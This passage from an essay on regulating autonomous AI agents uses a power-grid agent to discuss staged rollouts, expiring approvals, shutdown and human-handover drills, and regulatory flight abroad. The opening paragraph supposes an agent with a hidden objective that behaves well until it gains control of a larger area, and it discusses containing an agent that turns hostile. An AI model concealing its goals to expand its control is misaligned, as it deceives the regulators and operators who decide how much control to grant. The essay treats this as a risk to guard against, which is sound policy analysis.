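The grid operator might first give the agent control of a district with 50,000 customers. This would limit the damage from early mistakes, but an agent with a hidden objective could behave well until it controlled a larger area. A clean record alone should therefore not be enough for the regulator to extend the agent's control. Before each expansion, the operator should also show that it could contain the agent if it turned hostile in the larger area.

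Time limits would ease the dilemma of having to decide before the evidence exists. If permission to use an autonomous AI system expired after a year unless the regulator renewed it, a mistaken approval would end without anyone having to prove harm. Restrictions could also expire unless the regulator explained what evidence was still missing, so that a cautious early rule wouldn't last for decades through inertia.

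### Shutdown and handover

Switching off the booking company's agent might stop repairs for a day, but the grid has to keep running. Its shutdown procedure therefore has to include handing control back to human operators, who may be out of practice after a year of watching the agent. Casper and colleagues would have developers document whether they have shutdown procedures, and Wasil and colleagues want emergency plans that reach government officials as well as the company's leaders. The regulator could also require operators to take over without warning once a month and run the grid for several hours. If they can no longer do it, the power to order a shutdown, which California now wants for the state, would be of little practical use.

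These steps reduce the harm from a wrong guess about the agent's objectives and produce records that will help the regulator with her next decision, but they don't supply the missing proof about those objectives. They help much less if the danger begins while a developer is training or testing a model, before any grid operator has bought it.

### Would strict rules only move development abroad?

A company might respond to a strict law by training its models in another country. The first country would then lose jobs, tax revenue and influence, and the same dangerous model might still be built. GovAI, a research organisation, reports some evidence that companies treat countries differently, since developers have sometimes delayed or withheld new models in the European Union and the United Kingdom. But Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act, so strict regulation can't fully explain the delays.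 The evidence also concerns where companies release models rather than where they train them.

The objection is weak for the grid agent because the power lines can't move, and the vendor has to meet local rules wherever its engineers work. Similarly, a foreign aircraft manufacturer needs American approval to sell to American airlines. A large market can therefore set standards for companies based elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues add that safety failures could damage the reputation of American AI abroad, so a demanding standard may help exporters.

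The objection is much stronger against a national ban on training. The country with the ban would give up the benefits, yet a catastrophe that began in a foreign laboratory could still reach it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even an international ban would erode, because the techniques are well known, rivals can match the leading models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Supporters of computing caps reply that the most advanced chips are such a bottleneck, because only a few companies can make them. The chips give governments a way to detect and limit very large training runs. They help much less once anyone can download a capable model or developers can train an equally capable one with far fewer chips.

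A country acting alone can protect itself fairly well from agents that its own hospitals, banks and power companies want to buy. To limit development of the most dangerous models, it would need an agreement with the other countries able to build them, and each country would want to check that the others were complying.
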